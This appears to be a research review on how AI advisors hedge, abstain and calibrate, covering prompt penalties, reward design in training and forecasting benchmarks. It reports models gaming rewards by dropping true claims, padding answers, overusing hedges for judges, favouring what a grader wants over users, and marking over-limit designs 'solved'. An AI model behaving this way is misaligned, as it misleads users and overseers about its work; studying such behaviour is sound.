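Yang and Wang warn that the prompt both set a penalty and reminded the models that they could decline. The reminder may account for most of the effect. In a separate test with no points involved, they changed only the instruction on when to decline, and Opus 5's rejections of impossible beams rose from 3 to 10 out of 20. They also tried only one penalty, so it is unknown whether the models would have declined less often under a smaller one.

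### Whether models know how sure they are

When a model ignores a penalty for wrong answers, its confidence may be inaccurate, or it may be accurate but not guide the decision to answer. The ten models that Wang and colleagues tested showed both problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, Qwen3-Next reported an average confidence of 94%. A penalty of 10 justifies answering only at about 91% confidence or higher, so its decisions were often consistent with its stated confidence, which was badly inflated. GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of only 51% and answered anyway. Its decisions matched its stated confidence just 19% of the time.

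Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. All ten models scored better, but on the hardest questions they still averaged below zero at the high penalties because many of their confident answers were wrong.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first round the models had to choose an answer, and the researchers used the probability each model assigned to its choice as a measure of its confidence. In the second round the models could abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the difficulty or subject of the question did.

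To test whether confidence affected how often Gemma abstained, they computed the average difference between its internal activity on questions where it was confident and on questions where it wasn't. Adding that difference while Gemma worked on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be purely confidence in the answer. They counted Gemma as confident when its best answer was well ahead of the option to abstain, so the difference may also include a tendency not to abstain.

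Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level, and found that the models abstained more as that level rose. But according to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even when the level was 10%. If one of four options is right, the most likely option has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model following the instruction would have answered every question.

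To test separately how well models compare a probability with the threshold, Moon gave them the probability. The prompt showed a question, the model's own answer and a statement such as "the probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", then gave the threshold and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the twelve small models averaged 0.04, while two larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when they had to judge their own answers to ordinary questions, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points.

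A model may also reach the right judgment and then not act on it. When Yang and Wang asked Opus 5 only whether a load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 impossible designs. When they asked for a full set of calculations on the same designs, it accepted 21. In 15 of those 21 replies, it stated that the design was over the limit or printed a limit below the stated load or speed, yet still marked the problem "solved". Software that checked only the final label would have missed these errors, though someone who read the whole reply could have caught them.

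An overseer can avoid some of these failures by always asking for an answer and a separate estimate of how likely it is to be right, then applying the threshold to that estimate. In Moon's version, the small models checked their own answers, and Moon corrected their estimates using questions with known answers. The system then answered 46% of the questions at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It clearly outscored the "I abstain" line at 50% but not at 75%. The correction didn't always carry over to new kinds of question. When Moon fitted the correction on a general trivia set and applied it to PopQA, the system scored lower at 75% than one that answered nothing. A company that wants to set its own threshold for an advisor's answers therefore needs a scored record of similar questions.

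### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Models | What the prompt varied | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four leading models of late 2025 | Threshold, as credit for abstaining | Rose, but not enough |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten, from small to large | Penalty, with no threshold stated | Almost none |
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three open models | Threshold, with no points | Rose, but was too high at low thresholds |
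| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Each payoff separately | Large for the abstention reward, tiny for the penalty |
| Moon | Twelve versions of small open models | Threshold, as credit for abstaining | None, or a slight fall |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from whether the prompt stated the threshold. Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty, so a model had to derive the threshold before applying it. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold, as did Kumaran and colleagues, and both saw abstention rise.

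Another explanation, suggested by Zong and colleagues' results, is that models respond to a reward for abstaining and overlook a penalty for errors. But Kalai and colleagues found similar performance in a small check with the rule worded as a penalty, so this can't be the full explanation.

Moon's experiment used the same wording as Kalai and colleagues' and differed mainly in the models. Its questions included a sample of 200 from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. None of the four finished small models abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas the leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did. More capable models therefore seem to follow a stated threshold better, though still imperfectly. None of these experiments varied the penalty for the strongest models of autumn 2026. Yang and Wang tested several of those models, and two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol,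 rejected all 70 impossible designs without any penalty in the prompt.

### Strategic hedging or a habit

A model that is 70% sure and abstains because the overseer has announced a 75% threshold is hedging in response to the scoring rule, but it is reporting its doubt honestly. It would be hedging strategically if it were 90% sure and abstained anyway to avoid risking an error on its record. Another sign of strategic hedging would be stated confidence that fell as the penalty rose while the answers stayed just as accurate.

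That second sign didn't appear in Wang and colleagues' data. The ten models' stated confidence stayed level from the smallest penalty to the largest. The models mostly had the opposite fault of answering when they should have declined.

The excessive abstention in Moon's small models and in Llama 3 8B seems to be a habit set off by certain phrases. It looks more like strategic hedging because the models withhold right answers they could have given, but it appears even when the prompt mentions no stakes, and in Moon's models it doesn't increase when the stakes do. Rewording the prompt might correct such a habit, but changing the penalty won't.

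An overseer could tell shading from habit by giving the same questions to fresh copies of an advisor under different announced rules. The overseer would tell one copy nothing about scoring, another that errors will be penalized, and a third that unhelpful answers will be penalized. Each copy would have to give a best guess and a probability, even after answering "I don't know". If the probabilities fall only when errors are penalized, and the guesses stay as accurate, the advisor is shading its probabilities. If it abstains equally often under every rule, it is abstaining out of habit.

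So far, researchers have told models that their answers would be scored in points, without mentioning blame. They have not told a model that someone would review only its failures, or that a bad enough failure would lead to its replacement, although those conditions are the most likely to make a human advisor hedge. The points also had no consequences, because nobody used the totals to change the model. A model that disregards points mentioned in a prompt may still learn to hedge if its developer uses a score to adjust its weights during training.

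## How training rewards make language models hedge or commit

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a language model produce several replies to the same question, scores each one with a formula called the reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make replies with above-average scores more likely. After thousands of rounds, the behavior that earned rewards carries over into the model's later conversations. Training is therefore probably the strictest form of accountability an AI advisor faces, and an overseer who wants to know why an advisor hedges should ask what its developer rewarded.

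### Rewarding the confidence figure along with the answer

For questions with known answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as most tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

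A model gains nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. It would be perfectly calibrated and avoid the penalty, but it would give up the point for being right. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model does best to report a confidence of q = p, and its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should always give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns 0.

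If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier penalty, a model could do better by answering wrongly on purpose. An honest model whose best answer has probability p of being right would expect a reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 65%. At 50%, it would expect −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues show that a proper scoring rule with bounded penalties avoids the problem if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

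The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason for doubt. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and success rate when answers are grouped by confidence. The error was 0.37 after training with the usual reward and 0.03 with the researchers' reward, at almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). On mathematics problems, their reward cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

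A model that always stated 62% would have been at least as well calibrated, but its Brier loss would have been about 0.235. The trained model's loss was 0.21, so its confidence was, on average, modestly higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The improvement in calibration also partly carried over to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike those used in training, the usual reward raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new one lowered it to 0.21. An advisor with an error of 0.21 is still badly calibrated, so a company shouldn't assume that good calibration on a developer's tests will hold for warehouse plans.

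### Why honest scoring rules train different forecasters

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used scoring rules to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to forecast real events. They trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions built from news events, such as whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff. For each question, the model read summaries of articles published before the forecast date, then gave eight separate forecasts. The researchers trained five versions that differed only in the reward and tested them on 965 new questions.

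All five rewards were strictly proper: three standard rules (the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores) and two "beta" rules, which let the designer choose where on the probability scale mistakes are penalized most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

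| Reward | Brier loss | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

About 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have had a Brier loss of 0.204. The untrained model already beat that, and training with the Brier reward more than doubled the margin. The small differences near the top of the table mean little. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for the Brier and logarithmic rewards, the logarithmic one did slightly better even on Brier loss, at 0.1651 against 0.1662. It also remained better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066.

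Every proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the same honest probability, but different rules still produce different forecasters because a model reaches that optimum only with unlimited training. In practice, it learns from a few sampled forecasts and one outcome per question, and the rules differ in how much better they score one imperfect forecast than another.

Suppose a model forecasts an event at 5% in one reply and 10% in another, and the event happens. The logarithmic reward is higher for the 10% forecast by ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, which is about seven times the difference between forecasts of 55% and 50%. The Brier reward is higher by 0.09, only about twice the corresponding difference. Training on the logarithmic reward therefore discourages forecasts that are too low much more strongly than training on the Brier reward does.

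Beta(8,8) does the reverse. It penalizes a small misreport less than a thousandth as much when the true chance is 10% as when it is 50%. Most of the events in the training questions didn't happen, so many honest forecasts should have been low, and this rule barely rewarded the model for getting them right. That would explain why its calibration was the worst of the five, although one training run is weak evidence.

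The rewards also changed how much the models wrote, though no reward depended on length. Replies averaged 363 tokens (word fragments) with the spherical reward and 2,692 with Beta(8,8). The Beta(8,8) model was the least accurate of the trained models, but an overseer who took long reasoning as a sign of diligence would have preferred it.

Turtel and colleagues also estimated where the gains came from. The Brier reward added more information about which events would happen, while the logarithmic reward reduced random error more, and this difference held in repeated runs. A company that acts on a single forecast may want the steadier model, but one that averages many forecasts may prefer the better-informed model, because averaging cancels much of the random error. With either reward, removing a consistent bias accounted for nearly 60% or more of the estimated gain. A company with a scored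 record of past forecasts could have corrected much of that bias itself, as it can for an advisor that consistently shades its numbers.

### Training a model to abstain at a chosen threshold

A developer can also use training to teach a model when to say "I don't know". In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) stated a confidence threshold t in each prompt and trained Qwen3-14B with a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. As with the penalties that researchers have announced in prompts, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds t.

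Before this training, the model answered 79% of the trivia questions in the test, and 43% of its answers were wrong. After training at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, it answered 28%, and 22% of those answers were wrong. Its average score rose from −0.141 to 0.009, barely above the zero it would have scored by never answering. The test used different thresholds from training, 65% and 85%.

The model had become much more cautious without learning to follow the threshold stated in the prompt. Raising that threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions it answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The same change reduced the share by 2.2 points in a control version, whose reward always used 75% whatever the prompt said. The control scored worse on average, but results varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues could not tell whether tying the reward to the stated threshold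 helped.

They point out one reason the threshold is hard to learn. With a threshold of 60%, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. With a threshold of 90%, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. The gap between right and wrong is 1 in both cases, and training depends only on how each reply's reward compares with the others in its group. If all eight replies to a question attempt an answer, the threshold has no effect on what the model learns. It matters only when at least one reply is "I don't know", and a model that starts out answering almost everything rarely gives that reply.

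Terven and colleagues got better results with a separate checker. Without changing the original model, they trained a copy of it to judge whether its answers were right, then released only the answers whose estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. This system answered 31% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Filtering by the original model's own confidence, adjusted on questions with known answers, had released answers to 20% of the questions, and 23% of those were wrong. But on a second set of questions, the checker scored below a system that never answers, so a company would again have to tune it on questions like its own.

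### Penalties that produce thin answers

Long answers give a model more ways to avoid a penalty, because it can leave things out. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with a judge model that split each answer into claims and checked them against documents. An answer earned 1 point if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise. The judge could deduct up to 0.2 for an uninformative answer.

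This favours shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 14 claims passes 49% of the time and one with 6 claims passes 74% of the time. Dropping eight claims raises the expected reward by 0.25, more than the largest possible deduction for being uninformative.

The models did give shorter answers. On questions about a supplied document, MiMo-7B went from 14.2 claims per answer to 6.2, while the share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from 35% to 82%. Based on these counts and the accuracy of individual claims, the average answer lost about two unsupported claims and about six supported ones.

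Saying less was a better tradeoff for Qwen3-4B when it had to answer from memory. It went from 16.6 claims to 5.2, losing about nine false claims and two true ones. Most of its original claims were false, so making fewer was closer to honesty than to evasion. An overseer who counts claims or hedges can't tell honesty from evasion without also checking what the model left out.

Caution was also easier to learn than accuracy. In training on short questions, Wang and colleagues gave the model MiMo 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Its wrong answers on a trivia test dropped sharply in the first 40 training steps, and its right answers increased noticeably only after that. Stopping then would have produced an advisor that declined more questions but answered few more correctly.

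Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep long answers informative. The first gave a point whenever a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's. This hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge counted the original's many errors against it. The second rewarded the model according to how many claims it made compared with the original. It produced longer answers, but they were the least accurate of all.

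A penalty based on the share of false claims creates another loophole. *Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes how a medical model can dilute its errors with safe remarks. An answer with two false claims out of ten has an error rate of 20%, and adding ten true but trivial claims halves it. The model can also resort to short, conservative answers. The team merges repeated claims and gives more weight to those most closely related to what the answer says, so padding dilutes errors less.

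The team also made the penalty depend on the answer's score on its medical task, which ranges from 0 to 1. The penalty is almost zero below 0.75 and applies in full above 0.95. This lets a model learn to reason before it is penalized much for errors, but it can also give a worse answer a higher reward. If 30% of the weighted claims are false, an answer with a task score of 0.9 ends up with about 0.62 points, while one with a task score of 0.8 ends up with about 0.78 because less of the penalty applies to it.

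Photo captions are useful for studying the trade-off between avoiding false claims and including more facts, because a judge can check the picture for facts a caption omitted. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), researchers trained a captioning model with a judge that gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. They instructed the judge to penalize strategic hedging and value coverage of the picture. Even so, the captions became shorter, with fewer false claims and more missing facts. A single score doesn't show whether a caption gained by being more accurate or by saying less.

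The researchers then had the judge compare each caption with a reference caption, check every difference against the picture, and count omissions as errors too. On a public test of descriptive detail, the model scored 69.5 before this training, 71.5 after training with the new reward, and between 65.8 and 67.9 after training with the single score. Baichuan's gate adjusts how much errors count, while this reward also penalizes omissions.

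### Judges that prefer hedged wording

Some rewards favour hedged wording itself. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) reworded 96 answers that a model had given to questions about images, keeping the content the same. They changed "there is" to "there appears to be", for example, and added openings that mentioned the visual information in the image. Three judge models then scored both versions. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the original answers an average of 2.38 and the reworded ones 2.58. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each scored the reworded answers 0.17 higher on average.

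The edits combined hedges with stock openings, so the experiment can't show how much the hedges contributed. The edits may also have changed the content, since "there appears to be a dog" is a weaker claim than "there is a dog" and arguably a smaller mistake if there is no dog. But a judge that gives credit for the weaker claim when there is no dog should also deduct something for it when the dog is plainly there.

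Liang and colleagues then examined how this preference affects training. Developers often show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that a judge preferred. In one large set of such pairs, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After training on them, the model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and 4.1 times as many instances of "seems to be". To avoid this, they replaced the judge with a measure based on the concepts active inside the model. It counts how many of the concepts active when the model processes an answer are also active when it processes the image. It ignores concepts that are active only for text, including those for hedging phrases. Training on pairs labelled this way reduced false descriptions more than training on the judges' labels did.

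A weak preference for hedging can dominate training because of the same arithmetic that keeps a model that always answers from learning the threshold. If eight replies to a question are all correct, the credit for correctness cancels when training compares them, and the only difference left to learn from is how much each reply hedges.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, deliberately rewarded a language model for hedging. They first trained a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a reply, using pairs of replies. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred reply followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 20%, both were equally good and the preferred one was more hedged. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to earn high scores from the reward model. Its replies improved at first, then got worse as hedging words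 multiplied. Asked a riddle whose answer was a casino, the model answered early in training with a casino or "possibly a nightclub", and by step 112 it was putting "possibly" into sentence after sentence. Even when only 10% of the pairs favoured hedges, it eventually got worse at following instructions.

Their repair makes the reward coarser. They scored each reply several times with random parts of the reward model switched off, to see how much the scores varied. Replies whose scores were too close to separate reliably then received the same reward, so a slight preference for "possibly" no longer affected it. With this change the model hedged less, and on the riddle it committed to one answer, a casino. However, the coarser reward sometimes misses real differences between replies. One reward model's accuracy in telling good replies from bad ones fell from 97% of pairs to 83%, though another's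 fell only from 99% to 97%.

*ClaimDiff-RL* addresses hedging more directly, by discounting the reward when a caption hedges too often. It allows one hedging phrase for every 90 words and multiplies the score by about 0.905 for each extra one, so five extra hedges cut the score to 61% of its original value. The discount reduced the trained model's hedging from 1.75 to 0.89 phrases per 100 words. False claims per caption changed from 1.60 to 1.52 and missing facts from 0.76 to 0.80. Removing hedges that covered real doubt should have led to more false claims, so these results suggest that most of the lost hedges were unnecessary. But the hedging count is a lenient measure, because it uses the same phrases that the discount penalizes, and the model may have found other ways to be vague.

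Applying this kind of discount to an advisor on warehouse plans would be risky. The picture shows whether "possibly red" was a reasonable description, but no one can tell how much doubt is warranted just by looking at a plan. A fixed allowance of "might" and "could" would penalize an honest advisor whenever the evidence was unusually thin. A proper scoring rule for stated probabilities avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone identifying hedges to penalize.

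### Strategy or habit

These experiments show that training can make a model hedge more than necessary, but they do not show whether the hedging is a habit or an attempt to produce what the grader rewards.

Most of the evidence here suggests that models hedge out of habit. A model that puts "possibly" into a riddle about a casino has no plausible criticism to protect itself from. Wang and colleagues found something similar with refusals. They trained a model on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested it without that instruction, it declined none of the unanswerable questions, so its caution depended on a phrase in the prompt.

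*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about their grader, which none of those studies had done. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted, so reinforcement learning had made the model more inclined to do so.

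That evidence comes from one model and one run, and developers normally add safety training before release. If the result holds more widely, an advisor given the same evidence could hedge heavily when it believes its grader values caution and speak firmly when it believes its grader values confidence. Its track record under one grader would then be a poor guide to its advice under another.

The same method could improve the test that gives copies of an advisor different scoring rules. A developer could teach one copy that its grader punishes confident errors while its users want plain answers, and teach another copy the reverse, instead of stating the rules in a prompt. If each copy's probabilities for the same plans favour what its grader wants over what its users want, the advisor is adjusting its stated probabilities to suit its grader.

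## The records of AI forecasters and the hedges in ordinary AI answers

Any effect of training on an advisor's hedging should appear in its forecasts, if they were recorded before anyone knew the answers. Two public benchmarks, ForecastBench and FutureEval, record such forecasts from AI systems. They ask about events that haven't happened yet, so a system can't look up the answers or have learned them in training.

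### How the two benchmarks keep score

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from published data such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and similar sites. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents works as a forecast of 36%. Forecasters see the price as it stood ten days before their answers are due.

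In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, uses ForecastBench's public code to explain how the benchmark scores market questions. It subtracts the Brier loss of the market's price on the due date from the forecaster's Brier loss, so a lower score is better. For example, 39 superforecasters had a loss of 0.083 on 57 questions where the market's loss was 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. The benchmark then converts this score to an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns about 50. To be ranked, a system must answer at least 95% of the questions, and any missing answer counts as 50%. An advisor therefore can't protect its average by skipping hard questions, which is possible on some forecasting sites.

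The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for bots that use language models to research and answer questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them. The organisers then compared the professionals, as a team, with a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals hadn't answered. Those ten bots owed part of their rank to luck, but choosing them on separate questions kept that luck from inflating their results against the professionals.

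The comparison uses a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and h is the probability the humans gave it. If the bots gave that outcome 50% and the humans gave it 52%, the bots score −3.9.

### AI and expert forecasters in 2026

Several AI systems have become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The best system came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind reached the same level. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

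The superforecasters answered in July 2024, so they and the AI systems answered different questions, and the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, says the results fit parity between the two groups better than an AI lead. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

An advisor that sees the market price can also score well by repeating it. Dominus calculated what a pure copier would earn on market questions:

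| Forecaster | Index in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't shown the market price, and worse than copying the price when they were. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. The article describes this as losing to the price they were shown, but the adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which was somewhat more accurate. Compared with the price they were shown, 204 of the 273 ranked entries did no better than they would have by copying it.

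Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the parity finding partly on these grounds, noting that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, and the superforecasters saw the prices too. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both scored well above the copier, so both seem to have added something to the market prices. An overseer whose advisor can look up a consensus forecast should measure what the advisor adds to it.

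The index is also unreliable for comparing scores over time. Although none of the superforecasters' forecasts had changed, their score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because the pool of market questions had become harder.

In FutureEval, the bots have closed most of a once large gap with the professionals. The table combines the latest figures, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), with earlier ones from Metaculus. A negative score means the professionals did better.

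| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer interval follows from the reported p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points in more than nine tournaments out of ten. The professionals' lead is therefore no evidence that they are better, but it isn't evidence of a tie either, because the interval includes a lead of about six points for either side. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

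An overseer needs about (2.8s/d)² questions to have an 80% chance of confirming a gap of d points, where s is the standard deviation of scores across questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points and the standard deviation about 42, so 35 questions would have been enough. The spring 2026 gap was 1.25 points, with a standard deviation of about 18, and confirming it would take roughly 1,600 questions. Confirming the summer gap of 0.26 would have taken more than a thousand times as many questions as the tournament had, or almost four centuries of tournaments at three a year.

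Few overseers would need this much precision. A gap of 0.26 points separates giving the right outcome a 50% chance from giving it 50.13%. An overseer should decide in advance how large a difference would change which advisor it uses, then collect enough questions to detect a difference of that size.

### Whether AI forecasters are too timid or too sure

Two advisors with the same average score may have opposite faults, one understating its confidence and the other overstating it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, 76% of them in sports, and gave every model the same news sources and the current market price. GPT-5's Brier loss was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error, but GPT-5 was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.042 compared with the market's 0.069.

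That measure of calibration ignores the direction of each error, so it can't distinguish underconfident models from overconfident ones. But the models often gave forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and OpenAI's o3, the best calibrated of them, was almost always right when it did. A model that heavily shaded its forecasts towards 50% would have made few forecasts that extreme.

Other evidence suggests that models are overconfident. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel that found leading models systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions and mostly less accurate than the base rate. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI agents forecast nearly as well as the best humans but are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Seeing the market price may have made the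 models that Yang and colleagues tested more cautious, but the results could also differ because the studies used different models and questions.

Li, Li and Cong's own results are harder to interpret. They gave six older models 3,000 questions from another market, Polymarket, without providing news or prices. On the more recent questions, the four Claude models had Brier losses of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. The models' errors were more alike on recent questions than on older ones, and from this they conclude that leading models converge on "the same hedged predictions". But models that were all confidently wrong about the same events would also have similar errors. And a forecaster who has read no news should usually stay fairly close to the base rate.

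This test also shows the advantage of asking about the future. It treated questions settled after June 2025 as new to all the Claude models, but it lists January 2026 as the training cutoff for one of them, so that model may have learned some of the answers.

Results from FutureEval's spring tournament suggest that the bots gave less extreme probabilities than the professionals. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Suppose the professionals say 95% and the bots 85% for events that happen 90% of the time. The bots score 11 points less than the professionals each time the event happens and 110 more each time it doesn't, so the professionals win nine questions in ten but the totals are almost equal. However, the bots also did relatively well on questions with numerical answers, which could have produced the same pattern.

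A forecaster who knows less should give less extreme probabilities, so even if the bots' forecasts were milder, they weren't necessarily hedging to protect themselves. Yang and colleagues found that markets reflect breaking news faster than models do as an event approaches, so a model's honest estimate may be 80% when the market price has reached 97%.

Bot makers also make forecasts less extreme to improve accuracy. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winners average several forecasts, recalibrate the result, and cap it at a minimum and a maximum. If three runs give 97%, 90% and 70%, the average is about 86%, less extreme than two of the three. A cap makes sense because bots misread questions. If one in fifty of a bot's near-certain answers rests on a misreading and is no better than a coin toss, the bot should forecast about 99%, even when its reasoning points to 99.9%. A model may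 also have learned in training to give less extreme forecasts.

An overseer with a long enough record can correct forecasts that are consistently underconfident, whether or not the advisor deliberately shades them.

### Hedges in answers that nobody scores

Most people who ask an AI for advice get prose, with whatever hedges the model includes. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether those hedges warn readers of mistakes. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that lacked an essential detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

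The sensible reply to the second version is to ask which chief is meant. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 34% of the incomplete questions and guessed on the rest. Of these guesses, 52% were wrong, compared with 39% of attempted answers for the complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 guesses stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing.

Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so the share of wrong answers that expressed no doubt must be somewhat lower. Only about 2% used strong wording such as "definitely".

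The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Sadi and colleagues measured how well wording separates the two using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The models scored 0.56, because most pairs tied. Discarding every hedged answer would have cut the error rate only from about 44% to 40%, and more than a third of the discarded answers would have been right.

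The models don't seem to have been hedging to avoid blame. They hedged only about one answer in six and were not detectably more likely to hedge a wrong answer when the question was incomplete. Other models may behave differently. Even among these five, the share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% to 83%. The study tested no proprietary systems and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and its instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedges.

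The two raters also marked many replies as wrong answers when those replies only asked for the missing information. Because both made this mistake, their close agreement hid it. The researchers later reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. An overseer could easily make the same mistake and penalize an advisor for asking the right question.

### Turning hedged prose into probabilities

To score prose, an overseer first has to turn it into probabilities, for example by using how often answers with similar wording have been right. In Sadi and colleagues' data, hedged answers were right 36% of the time and the others 60%. Using those two figures as forecasts gives an average Brier loss of about 0.239. Giving every answer the overall 56% chance of being right gives 0.247, so these hedges contained very little information.

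Another way is to ask readers what probability a statement conveys to them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses several language models as the readers and keeps the full distribution of their estimates. The average indicates how confident the statement sounds, and the spread indicates how much the readers disagree.

An overseer could then score each reading with the Brier rule and average the results. This gives

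(m − outcome)² + v,

where m is the average reading and v is the variance of the readings. Vague wording therefore costs the advisor v whatever happens. Suppose half the readers of Kent's "serious possibility" take it to mean 20% and the other half 80%. The phrase then costs 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 whether or not the attack comes, while a plain "50%" costs 0.25.

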